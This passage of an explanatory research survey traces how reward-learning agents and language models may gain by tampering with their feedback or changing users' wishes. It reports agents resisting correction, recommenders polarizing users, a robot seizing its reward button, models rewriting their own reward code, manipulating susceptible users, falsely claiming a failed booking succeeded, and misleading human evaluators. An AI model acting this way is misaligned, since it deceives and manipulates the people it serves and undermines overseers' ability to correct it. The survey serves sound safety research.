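If the agent considers the effect of the new likelihood, it predicts that it will consult the expert afterwards. Under its current likelihood, the expert's answers are noise, so it expects acting on them to be worth 0 on average. It expects avoiding the terminal and asking the fool to be worth 1, because it believes the fool is truthful. It therefore avoids the terminal and achieves an average true value of 0. As before, the considering agent resists correction, but here it does so to protect its likelihood.

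The combined agent plans as if it will always use its current likelihood. It expects to ask the fool on either route, so it values both routes at 1 and has no reason to avoid the terminal. If it passes the terminal, it gets the correct likelihood, asks the expert and achieves a true value of 1. Under either likelihood, it would go out of its way for feedback that it thinks is informative, which the plain ignoring agent would not do.

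Drawing this agent takes extra work, because an ordinary causal influence diagram assumes that all decision-makers share the same beliefs, and here the agent's later self may have a different likelihood. Everitt and Hutter point to Harsanyi's standard result in game theory, which turns a game between players with different beliefs into one between players with the same beliefs and different information.

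The combination also has the ignoring agent's weakness, now at the level of the learning process. The agent has a reason to keep the feedback button working, but no reason to protect the terminal through which the user replaces the learning process, unless its current objective gives it one. The combination also still depends on the earlier assumptions. If other people can inspect L_t and treat the agent differently because of what they see, there is again a path from the learning process to the state, and the agent may want to change L_t.

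Indifference also does not undo anything the agent did under the old process. For example, an agent may underestimate the chance that its user objects to forceful questioning. The user can correct it later without resistance, but the agent may already have interrogated somebody. The first learning process must therefore be good enough to keep the agent from actions that are harmful or that prevent its own replacement. The likelihood does not have to be exactly right, but the paper offers no test of when a process is good enough.

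## 2021 to 2026: When the agent can change what the user wants

Every remedy so far treats the intended reward function, Θ*, as something the agent can learn about but not change. That is reasonable when a user wants diamonds during a short game, but much less so when a user reads a recommender's posts every day, because the posts can change what the user wants.

To represent this, the modeller can split Θ* into Θ*_1, Θ*_2 and Θ*_3, the user's wishes at each step. Each depends on the one before, and a new arrow runs into it from the current state, which includes whatever the agent has told or shown the user. A direct learner, which scores each state by the user's wishes, now has the path

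A_1 → S_2 → Θ*_2 → R_2.

This path does not pass through any of the agent's later actions, so the agent may gain by changing what the user wants as well as by learning it.

Suppose the user values a diamond in the goal area at +1 and a rock at −1, and the agent knows this. Delivering only the diamond is worth 1. If the agent first persuades the user to like rocks and then delivers both objects, the result is worth 2 under the user's new preferences and 0 under the old ones. The direct learner chooses persuasion, even if its likelihood is perfect and the user answers every question truthfully. The robot that promised its user a luxurious afterlife for choosing rocks was corrupting its evidence, but if the promise makes the user really want rocks, the evidence is accurate and the objective is at fault.

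The result that a direct learner cannot expect to shift its own beliefs also stops holding, because its proof assumes that the agent's policy cannot affect Θ*. If an agent is initially 50 percent sure that its user wants rocks, and can persuade anyone to want them, it expects to become 100 percent sure, and that belief will be correct because the user will then want rocks.

The new arrow affects each design differently:

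| Agent | Path through the user's wishes | What happens to the earlier claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | A_1 → S_2 → Θ*_2 → D_2 → Θ_2 → R_2 | There was no guarantee, and the agent has another way to get lenient feedback |
| Considers time-inconsistency | A_1 → S_2 → Θ*_2 → D_2 → Θ_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R^1_3 | It still wants only to preserve its reward function, but can do so by keeping the user from changing their mind |
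| Ignores time-inconsistency | None in its planning model, if the user's wishes do not affect later states | The claim holds under that condition |
| Direct learner | A_1 → S_2 → Θ*_2 → R_2 | The agent can gain by changing the user's wishes |
| Counterfactual | None into the hypothetical episode, under the same condition | The claim holds, but the agent must predict how the user's wishes would have developed under the safe policy |

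The condition in the table is a version of the privacy assumption, and it often fails because people act on their wishes. For example, if an agent earns points for delivered rocks, and a user who likes rocks will help carry them, even the ignoring agent has an incentive to make the user like rocks.

A designer could tell the direct learner to serve Θ*_1 permanently, which removes the path through which it could gain by changing what the user wants. But when the user later says "no more rocks", the agent must decide whether it misunderstood the user at the start or the user changed their mind. If it concludes that the user changed their mind, it will keep delivering rocks.

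*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) avoids the problem by assumption. In its model, a person and an assistant play repeatedly for a shared reward. The person's preference can differ in every round, as when tastes change with the seasons. But the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before the game begins, so the assistant cannot influence it.

Even when the user's wishes are fixed, an assistant may gain from controlling what the user believes. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) gives three reasons for an assistant to interfere with what the user observes, even though both want the same outcome. Interference can communicate something only the assistant knows. It can also reveal the user's preferences through the choices they make with restricted information. And if the user makes more mistakes with complete information,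 the assistant may withhold some to make the decision easier. The second reason disappears if the user acts optimally or can state their preferences directly.

### User tampering in recommenders

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) applies this kind of analysis to platforms that recommend news and posts. The state is typically a record of the user's recent clicks, an action is a recommendation, and the reward is engagement, such as a click.

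The record of clicks leaves something out. Suppose two students have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The system's state is the same for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add the user's interests to the diagram as a hidden feature of the environment, Θ^T. In the notation used so far, this gives the path

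A_1 → Θ^T_2 → S_3 → R_3.

The first recommendation changes the user's interests, which affect whether the user clicks on the second one.

User tampering occurs when a system influences its user's interests to get more engagement later. It is *learnable* if the system has an instrumental goal to affect those interests. A system *exploits* it if, in some state, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations could not change interests. The definition of exploiting is broad, since it would also cover a system that learned to avoid posts that make users lose interest in everything.

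Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that changing what the user wants is not reward tampering, because the reward function stays as the designer wrote it. They call it "transition tampering", because the user is part of the environment. The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues had suggested that social manipulation might count as reward-function tampering. Which label fits depends on whether the modeller treats the user's reactions as part of the reward function or as part of the state. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes this as a general drawback of causal influence diagrams, since it can be unclear which nodes and arrows are right for a given training setup.

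The choice affects which remedies apply. If the reward function is "one point per click", scoring the future with the current reward function changes nothing, because that function never changes. Direct learning, the counterfactual design and the agent that considers time-inconsistency all assume that the hidden quantity does not affect the states. That assumption fails here because the user's interests determine the clicks, which are the state.

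Kasirzadeh and Evans see more promise in a version of the ignoring agent that scores recommendations by a model of the user's original preferences, as in the content-recommendation example. But people's preferences also change for reasons unrelated to the system. If a user becomes interested in politics after an election, a system with an old model will keep treating them as uninterested. Updating the model from the user's clicks would let the system's influence on the user affect the scores again.

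### What the simulated recommender learned

The experiment has a system make 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user has a probability of clicking on each source. In that order, the probabilities start at 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for a "strong left" user and at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 for a centrist. The other users are a "moderate left" user and two right-wing users who mirror the left-wing ones.

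Whenever a simulated left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, though the probability cannot exceed 0.75. The reverse happens for right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from studies that found exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization. They meant it to give the agent a simple opportunity for tampering, not to model opinion realistically.

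They trained a Q-learning agent on these users and then ran its policy 10,000 times with each. With left-wing users, the agent spent roughly the first quarter of the episode recommending centrist and left-wing articles to identify their leaning. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half it mostly recommended left-wing articles to the users, who had by then become more left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use a polarizing strategy on the centrist, who could not be polarized in the simulation. It followed the same three phases with users it had not encountered in training.

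An invented polarization factor shows how tampering can increase expected clicks. If each right-wing article raises the strong left user's probability of clicking left-wing articles by 10 percent, seven of them bring it from 0.4 to the limit of 0.75. The system then expects 0.7 clicks from those seven articles and 17.25 from the remaining 23, or about 18 in total, compared with 12 from recommending left-wing articles throughout. With a factor of 2 percent, tampering would never increase the total, because the later gain would be smaller than the clicks lost by recommending right-wing articles.

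The agent did only slightly better than simpler methods. A baseline that recommended at random for the first third of the episode, then stayed with the most successful source, earned a similar total. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because retraining repeatedly led to the tampering policy even though a safer one was nearly as good. But the baseline also showed users some opposing articles by chance, so it gained from polarization too. Kasirzadeh and Evans did not report a comparison with an agent trained on users whose interests stay fixed, which would have matched their second definition directly.

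The users in this simulation also cannot react to what the system is doing. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. If a user clicks on everything, their opinion approaches a weighted average of their original opinion and the recommended one. For example, if the original opinion has an invented weight of 0.3, a user who starts at −1 and keeps seeing content at +1 ends up at −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.4. If the same user gradually uses the platform less, their opinion returns to −1. How much a recommender gains from changing its users therefore depends partly on whether they notice and leave.

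### Removing the user's mind from the objective

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposed a general way to remove the incentive without deciding what users ought to want. The designer divides the state into a robust part, S, and a delicate part, Z. State is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example, since a designer may have no right to rank them. The market price of an asset is another, because deliberately influencing it may be illegal.

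The agent then maximizes only those effects of its actions that do not pass through Z. It works as follows:

```
choose a default action or policy
predict how Z would develop under that default
for each possible action:
    simulate S and the rewards that follow from the action,
        using the predicted Z at every step
    add up the rewards
take the action with the highest total
```

In the diagram for this objective, no arrow runs into Z from the agent's actions or from the robust state they affect. No directed path runs from an action through Z to the reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

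Suppose a recommender's user visits 10 times a month, sees one post per visit and clicks on 40 percent of them, for 4 clicks. Better service would raise visits to 12, for 4.8 clicks. Inflammatory posts would leave visits at 10 but change the user's opinions so that the user clicks on 70 percent of posts, for 7 clicks. An ordinary agent picks the inflammatory posts. If the designer marks opinions as delicate and visits as robust, the agent scores the inflammatory posts at the original click rate, 10 × 0.4 = 4 clicks, and chooses better service, which still scores 4.8. If the designer had marked visits as delicate too, the agent would have gained nothing by earning the user's loyalty through better service.

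Several earlier remedies turn out to be special cases, which differ in what they treat as delicate and what they put in its place:

| Remedy | Delicate state | Value used instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting clicks from original opinions | The user's opinions | Their initial value |
| Current-reward-function optimization | The reward function | Its present value |
| Counterfactual design | The reward function | Its value under the safe policy |
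| Decoupled approval | The process that produces feedback | Its value under a second action drawn from the same policy |

For most problems, nobody can measure these objectives by experiment. The agent has to evaluate a world in which the robust state responds to its action while the user's mind develops as if the agent had taken the default action, and no real user is ever in that situation. Farquhar and colleagues note that a designer can calculate the objective in a simulator or approximate it with further assumptions. The designer also needs a causal model of the user and a way to observe beliefs, and must decide which parts of a person are delicate, which is partly an ethical question.

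### Why accidental influence remains

A path-specific objective makes the agent indifferent to Z. The agent uses the same predicted Z to score every plan, so two plans that differ only in how they change the user's mind get the same score. It will therefore not choose a plan in order to manipulate the user, but it will not give up any reward to avoid manipulating them.

The paper illustrates this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent barges the person into a river, takes the short path and gets 10. If the designer marks the person's position as delicate and fixes it at "on the path", the short path is worth nothing and the agent takes the long one.

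Farquhar and colleagues then made the agent act at random 10 percent of the time. Sometimes it barged the person into the river by accident, saw that the short path was open and took it. The objective gave it no incentive to be careful near the river. Its average reward was 1.43, compared with 1 for the agent that made no random moves. When they subtracted 11 for each barging, the average fell to 0.9.

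For this approach to be safe, the delicate state must also be *stable*, which means that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They say examples can show that a state is unstable, but proving stability is an open problem.

Their recommender experiment tested a case without it, using a simulation from earlier work by Krueger and colleagues in which users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Treating preferences as delicate reduced the drift in users' preferences over 100 runs, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and no effect on loyalty. Preferences still drifted, though, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were random. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly, which strengthens their interest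 in those topics.

The remaining influence can also be systematic. Suppose that users with their original opinions click on 40 percent of neutral posts and 45 percent of radicalizing ones. The agent recommends radicalizing posts because they get more clicks from users with those opinions. It has no incentive to radicalize anyone, but its recommendations affect users just as they would if it did.

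Ward, Everitt and colleagues compare path-specific objectives with impact measures in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*. Impact measures penalize the agent for any difference between the user's actual preferences and those they would have had without the agent. They write that impact measures "try not to influence", while path-specific objectives "don't try to influence". An impact measure would discourage radicalizing posts, but it would also give the agent a reason to stop users from developing new interests. They say that path-specific objectives do not prevent echo chambers, and that adding an impact measure would bring back some of the bad incentives.

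### Which of a person's wishes should count

Both approaches need a baseline for the user's preferences, but neither explains why that baseline should take precedence over what the user later wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) focuses on this question. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant may itself have caused the change by soothing her worries about her health, because doing so made her more satisfied.

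Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state θ to the usual states and actions. It covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges an outcome. Each θ has its own reward function, and the agent's action can affect both the next state and the next θ:

T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t).

A modeller could include θ in the state to get an ordinary decision process, but would still have to choose which reward function to use at each step. A process is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every θ that the person could reach.

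In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates each step of this at −100 before he is converted and +100 afterward. If doing nothing is worth 0, a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him, because it gets −100 for the first step and +100 for each later one, or 800 over ten steps. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable, so we cannot determine from the mathematics alone which Bob is right.

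Serving the user's original wishes can also go badly. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial wishes encourages him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him afterward, although he then rates every step at −10. The assistant has no incentive to change Derek's wishes, but they change once he becomes a poet.

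This is why they define an influence incentive more broadly than an instrumental control incentive. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. The recommender that radicalizes its users as a side effect has an influence incentive, even though its diagram contains no path through their opinions to the reward.

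### How far ahead the system plans

Some researchers had suggested that systems with short planning horizons would have less incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues show that a longer horizon can either increase or decrease this incentive. It makes more kinds of influence possible and gives the system more time to make up any reward it loses by influencing someone. Their proof covers a simple class of processes with two reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the changed person would give a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged person ever could, a system that maximizes ratings as they come in will have an incentive to cause the change once its horizon is long enough. For example, if the system loses 5 points by causing the change and then gains 0.1 more per step, the gain exceeds the loss after 50 steps.

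But a system with a short horizon can miss the costs of influence. Clickbait gets more engagement now and reduces the user's trust later, so a system that plans one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. One-step planning also leaves the system some reason to influence the user immediately. *MONA* proves that an action keeps a control incentive on the state that directly follows it, which could include the user's mind.

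### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which gives a different answer to the question of whose judgement counts.

| Objective | What scores each step | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person's wishes at that step | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | Their wishes at the end | Ignores the objections of their earlier self |
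| Initial reward | Their wishes at the start | Can lock those wishes in, or lead to a life the person hates |
| Natural-shifts reward | The wishes they would have had without the system | Still makes Derek a poet, and gives up on improving their wishes further |
| Constrained real-time reward | Their wishes at that step, with the natural development of their wishes as a constraint | Often allows only inaction |
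| Myopic reward | Their wishes now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of wishes that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to choose, and can still push the person away from those wishes |
| ParetoUD | Every set of wishes the person could have | Often allows only inaction |

Final reward makes Bob's case worse than real-time reward does. Ten steps of conspiracy theories score 1,000, because the converted Bob also approves of the first step. Converting him gives a higher score even if there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to standard training of language models on human preferences, in which people judge an answer after reading it. They classify current-reward-function optimization as close to initial reward, and path-specific objectives as close to natural-shifts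 reward.

The paper's own proposal, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if it is unambiguously desirable, meaning that every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be made better for one version without becoming worse for another. A tutor that both the present and the future student prefer to no tutor would pass. Every policy that shows Bob conspiracy theories fails because the original Bob rates it lower than doing nothing, so the system does nothing.

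Under unambiguous desirability, any version of a person that the system could bring about can veto a policy, however strange that version is. If a tutoring system could turn a student into someone who hates learning, that version of the student could veto the teaching, even if the system never makes that change. A more capable system can bring about more versions of the person, so the set of acceptable policies could shrink as capability grows.

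Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either risks undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. Their examples are tiny and use invented ratings, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail in practice. The analysis assumes that the designer knows the person's possible reward functions, how they change, and what would happen if the system did nothing. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the choice between objectives remains hard even with that knowledge. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably without a theory of how to account for changing preferences.

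### Telling good changes from bad ones

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers which changes in people's moral judgements a system should follow. A change may be legitimate, for instance because people form their preferences while making decisions and their later answers are better considered, or it may be random. A developer who thinks the change is legitimate can weight feedback by when it was given, while one who thinks it is noise can use training methods that tolerate noisy labels. The developer therefore has to know why the feedback changed, which the ratings may not reveal.

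*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers whole populations rather than one person, whose values also change through cultural drift, new generations and sudden changes in conditions. It criticizes personalized assistants for treating the preferences they currently infer as a fixed target. Studying populations makes the baseline harder to define, because someone who never used the system might still change their mind after talking to friends who did.

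*Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats alignment as the control of preferences that change through interaction. It acknowledges that this leaves the goal underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements, and it asks designers to state that decision. It also proposes stricter requirements for systems with more influence. A system with little effect on people would not need a model of how their preferences change. For more influential systems, it calls for evaluations that track long-term effects on people's judgements as well as their immediate satisfaction.

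## 2022 to 2026: Whether trained systems act on the incentive

A causal influence diagram shows what an agent could gain by changing its feedback if it pursues the quantity in the utility node. Training adjusts a neural network in response to rewards but does not directly install that quantity as a goal, so the resulting policy may or may not pursue reward. Everitt and colleagues left this question open in 2021 because they analysed only the training objective.

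### The argument that reward is not the goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that deep reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that care mainly about reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He later added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan with a model of the world.

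In the simplest of these methods, after the agent takes action a in state s and receives reward R, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

R · ∇ log π(a | s).

The reward only sets the size of a change that makes an action more likely. Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it doing so, such as recognizing trash and moving towards it. The button need not appear in those computations.

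The method also learns only from what the agent tries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot has a one-in-a-million chance per episode of pressing the button itself. After 10,000 episodes there is a 99 percent chance that it has never done so, in which case even a reward of 1,000 for pressing would have had no effect on its training. The planners of 2019, by contrast, simulate every policy, including the ones that press the button. Turner likewise points out that the theorems that guarantee an optimal policy require an agent to try everything, and that a real system that did so would soon destroy itself. The small experiments fit his argument. Q-learning found every manipulative strategy in the 36-state parents gridworld, while the REALab agents never discovered tampering when the registers were too far away.

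If the robot does learn that the button causes the updates, Turner expects it to leave the button alone, because pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and turn the robot into something that no longer tidies. The agent that considers time-inconsistency reasons the same way, and the robot shares its drawback. In a footnote to the essay, Quintin Pope adds that the robot would probably want control over the button anyway, to stop updates it doesn't endorse. But a trainer who wants the robot to stop tidying one room has to use that button. If Turner is right, developers should worry less about agents that seek lenient feedback and more about agents that resist feedback altogether.

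One reply to Turner is that training selects policies with high reward and so must produce policies that aim at reward. He answers that training selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue it.

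This answer works against the claim that reward-seeking *must* emerge, but it is weaker when the reward and the intended task diverge during training, for instance because a test is flawed or a rater is easily pleased. A policy that tracks the reward then scores higher than one that tracks the task, so training favours it. Turner accepts that an agent that pressed the button by accident early in training would learn to press it more. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the effects of pressing it, but a developer cannot keep an agent away from the people who rate its conversations.

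Language models also differ from the robot because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward may already be there to reinforce. Turner noted that he had not analysed this case.

### The argument that an advanced agent will intervene

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that plans in an unknown environment and has to learn what its goal is. If people send it a large reward because something about the world satisfies them, the agent has to work out what satisfied them. It may conclude that it was the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

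The tidying robot, for example, has one hypothesis that reward is for tidy rooms and another that reward is for the signal from the button. Both predict the same data on every ordinary day, and they differ only if a signal arrives while the room is untidy. If the robot presses the button while the room is untidy, it will record a reward of 1, as the signal hypothesis predicted.

The robot may seize the button even if it gives the signal hypothesis only a small probability. Suppose it can either tidy ten rooms for a total reward of 10, or seize the button and send itself 200 signals, which are worth 200 if the signals are what count and 0 if tidiness is. If the signal hypothesis has a probability of 10 percent, seizing the button has an expected value of 20, so the robot seizes it. It would tidy the rooms only if the probability were below 5 percent.

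This is another form of the direct learner's difficulty with its likelihood. The direct learner's designer specifies in advance how feedback relates to what the user wants and can rule out the signal hypothesis, whereas this agent has to decide from data that cannot determine the answer. Cohen and colleagues also discuss their main concerns about five proposed solutions: myopia (planning only a short way ahead), imitation learning, quantilization (choosing at random among fairly good actions instead of taking the best one), risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning. In an article for The Decoder, they wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

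The two arguments conflict less than their titles suggest, because Turner describes a network shaped by training updates, while Cohen and colleagues describe a planner that forms hypotheses about the source of its reward. They disagree about whether training will turn such a network into such a planner. Large language models are a hard case for both sides because developers commonly train them with policy-gradient methods, but the models can also write out plans and speculate about their graders. Experiments are needed to show which description fits them.

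### Testing whether a system adapts

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) framed the question as an experiment. It defines an agent as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe is well shaped to reduce the flow, but it would have the same shape if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left finds it with probability 0.3. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left most of the time and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left.

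To record such responses, Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism* node for every variable in the causal graph. The mechanism node specifies how the variable depends on its causes. For the mouse's position it is the slipperiness of the ice, and for the mouse's choice it is the mouse's decision rule. An arrow from the ice's mechanism to the decision rule means that the mouse behaves differently when the ice changes. Their algorithm then asks which of these responses would survive if a link were cut:

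- If the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse was, the mouse would stop caring how slippery the ice was. Position therefore matters to it only as a means.
- The response to the location of the cheese does not depend on anything further downstream, so finding the cheese is a utility node.
- If the mouse's choice had no effect on its position, the response to the cheese would disappear. The choice is therefore a decision node.

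The experimenter can thus work out the influence diagram from data instead of assuming it. Kenton and colleagues prove that this diagram is correct if, among other conditions, the agent always chooses optimally whatever the experimenter changes, and the experimenter can change every mechanism.

The same idea applies to feedback. Suppose a trained assistant flatters its raters in 60 percent of conversations, and the developer repeats the training with raters who ignore flattery when scoring. If the rate falls to 10 percent, the assistant flattered mostly because the original raters were susceptible to it. If the rate stays at 60 percent, the assistant probably picked up the habit from ordinary text. Kasirzadeh and Evans did not report this kind of comparison for their simulated recommender.

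Kenton and colleagues point out that whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects depends on whether we count the training process as part of the system. An installed thermostat won't adapt if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Similarly, reinforcement learning as a whole usually adapts, while the frozen policy it produces usually doesn't. Language models blur this distinction because, even with fixed parameters, they can read in their instructions that the rules have changed and act differently.

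### What the test reveals about the earlier diagrams

The method also exposed a weakness in diagram-based arguments, including the one about the content recommender that maximizes predicted clicks. That argument fails if the click predictor was trained on data from users whom recommendations had already changed, but the diagram looks the same whether or not it was. The graph with mechanism nodes shows the difference as a path from how people respond to recommendations, through the predictor, to the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret this path as goal-directed influence on people.

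They conclude that the graphical analysis is reliable only when no arrows run into the mechanisms of the chance and utility nodes. This restriction matters for learned reward functions. If a developer retrains the reward model on ratings of an earlier version's conversations, raters' reactions to persuasion help determine the next reward function, and a diagram of a single training run can leave that dependence out.

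A second example concerns actor-critic learning, in which one component, the critic, predicts the reward of each action and another, the actor, uses those predictions to choose actions. A modeller who draws only the critic as an agent, with the accuracy of its predictions as its utility, would wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence the world, because the state of the world lies on no path from the critic's decision to its utility. Paul Christiano had raised this problem in 2019. When applied to the underlying system, the algorithm finds two agents with different utilities, so the single-agent criterion gives no answer. A coarser diagram that merges the two agents does show an incentive to control the state and the reward.

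*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises three objections to the test. Two versions of essentially the same causal model can give different answers, because the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that labels some variables as mechanisms. The modeller must also include the agent's utility among the variables. Finally, the test gives a yes-or-no verdict instead of measuring how goal-directed a system is on a continuous scale. This last objection is relevant to the language-model experiments, most of which report how often a behaviour occurs.

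### Language models before 2025

A language model could raise its score in three ways that correspond to paths in the diagrams.

| What the model does | Path | Category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Produces work that scores well but fails the user | A_1 → S_2 → R_2 | Reward gaming |
| Edits the code or checklist that computes the score | A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2 | Reward-function tampering |
| Influences a rater whose judgements train the reward function | A_1 → S_2 → D_2 → Θ_2 → R_2 | Feedback tampering |

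*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether training on easy kinds of gaming leads to reward-function tampering. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious gaming, from agreeing with a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work counted as finished. They then gave it a task it had not trained on, in which it could access the code of its own reward function.

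The trained model rewrote the code in well under 1 percent of roughly 33,000 trials, and a comparison model without the training never did. Training the model to stop the early forms of gaming made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. Gaming can therefore spread to tampering, but it rarely did here, even after training designed to encourage it. The researchers tested ordinary retraining and oversight, but they did not test changing which reward function scores the model's plans.

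*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the results closest to feedback tampering. The team trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. Some of the trained models encouraged harmful habits in users who welcomed this, and some claimed that a failed booking had gone through. The model's words affected the user's state, which in turn affected the rating used as the reward. In one set of experiments, only 2 percent of users were susceptible to manipulation, and the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving acceptably with most of the others.

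Such selective behaviour is hard to explain as a general habit of flattery, since it depends on whether manipulation will work on the user. It is hard to catch with an evaluation that samples ordinary users. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and filtering the data with another model, which sometimes helped and sometimes led to subtler manipulation. They did not try a path-specific objective or any other remedy derived from the diagrams. The simulated users may also be easier to manipulate than real people, or manipulable in different ways.

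In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. They then asked people with limited time to judge whether the results were correct. Training made people more likely to approve the results, but the results were no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong results rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

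In this case a reward model trained beforehand computed the reward, and the evaluators' mistakes did not affect it, so the behaviour during training was reward gaming. If a developer had used those evaluators' judgements to train the next reward model, as happens when feedback collection continues, the same misleading answers would have become feedback tampering, even with no change in the model's behaviour.

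Something like this happened in a deployed product in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users found it excessively agreeable. The company said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The model's manner influenced the people who gave the ratings. OpenAI's account does not establish that the model was aiming to influence anyone, and nobody ran the comparison with indifferent users that would help to tell.

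*MONA*, by Farquhar and colleagues, tests one formal remedy on language models. In one programming task, a model first writes the tests and then the program that must pass them. An ordinary reinforcement learner can write easy tests in the first step and collect the reward in the second. The tests are part of what computes the reward, so the path resembles A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2, although the model had permission to write them. When training scored the first step only on an overseer's judgement, without credit for the later reward, the model gained nothing from easy tests and wrote better ones. The model could not manipulate the overseer's approval in this task, so the result does not show what happens when a model can.

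### Whether behaviour follows beliefs about the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ask almost exactly the question that Kenton and colleagues recommend, but about the trained model. They change what the model believes about its grader and measure whether its behaviour changes. They use "grader" to mean whatever scores the model, whether a reward model in training, the scoring program of an evaluation, or a monitor in deployment.

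Reading a model's written reasoning is not enough to tell whether it acts on the incentive. In one example, a version of a model from late in training was asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. But a model may act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and its written reasoning doesn't always match what it does. A model may also distrust a claim in a prompt about its grader.

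Højmark and colleagues therefore put the belief into the model by further training. They write documents in the style of papers, news articles and textbooks that all treat some invented fact as true, such as that graders reward a particular way of writing loops in code. A single belief would still prove little. If the model starts to write loops that way, it may have concluded that users like them, or the documents may simply have made the style more familiar. So they train two copies of the model on opposite stories:

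```
copy 1: the grader rewards style f; the user (or the developer) wants the opposite style
copy 2: the grader rewards the opposite style; the user (or the developer) wants f
grader gap = how often copy 1 uses f − how often copy 2 uses f
```

If copy 1 uses the style 80 percent of the time and copy 2 uses it 20 percent of the time, the gap is 60 percentage points. A model that always serves the user would have a negative gap, and one unaffected by the stories would have a gap near 0.

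Højmark and colleagues applied this to several versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. When the stories set two other authorities against each other, such as the user against the developer, the gap stayed near zero, so reinforcement learning probably had not simply made the model more obedient to everyone.

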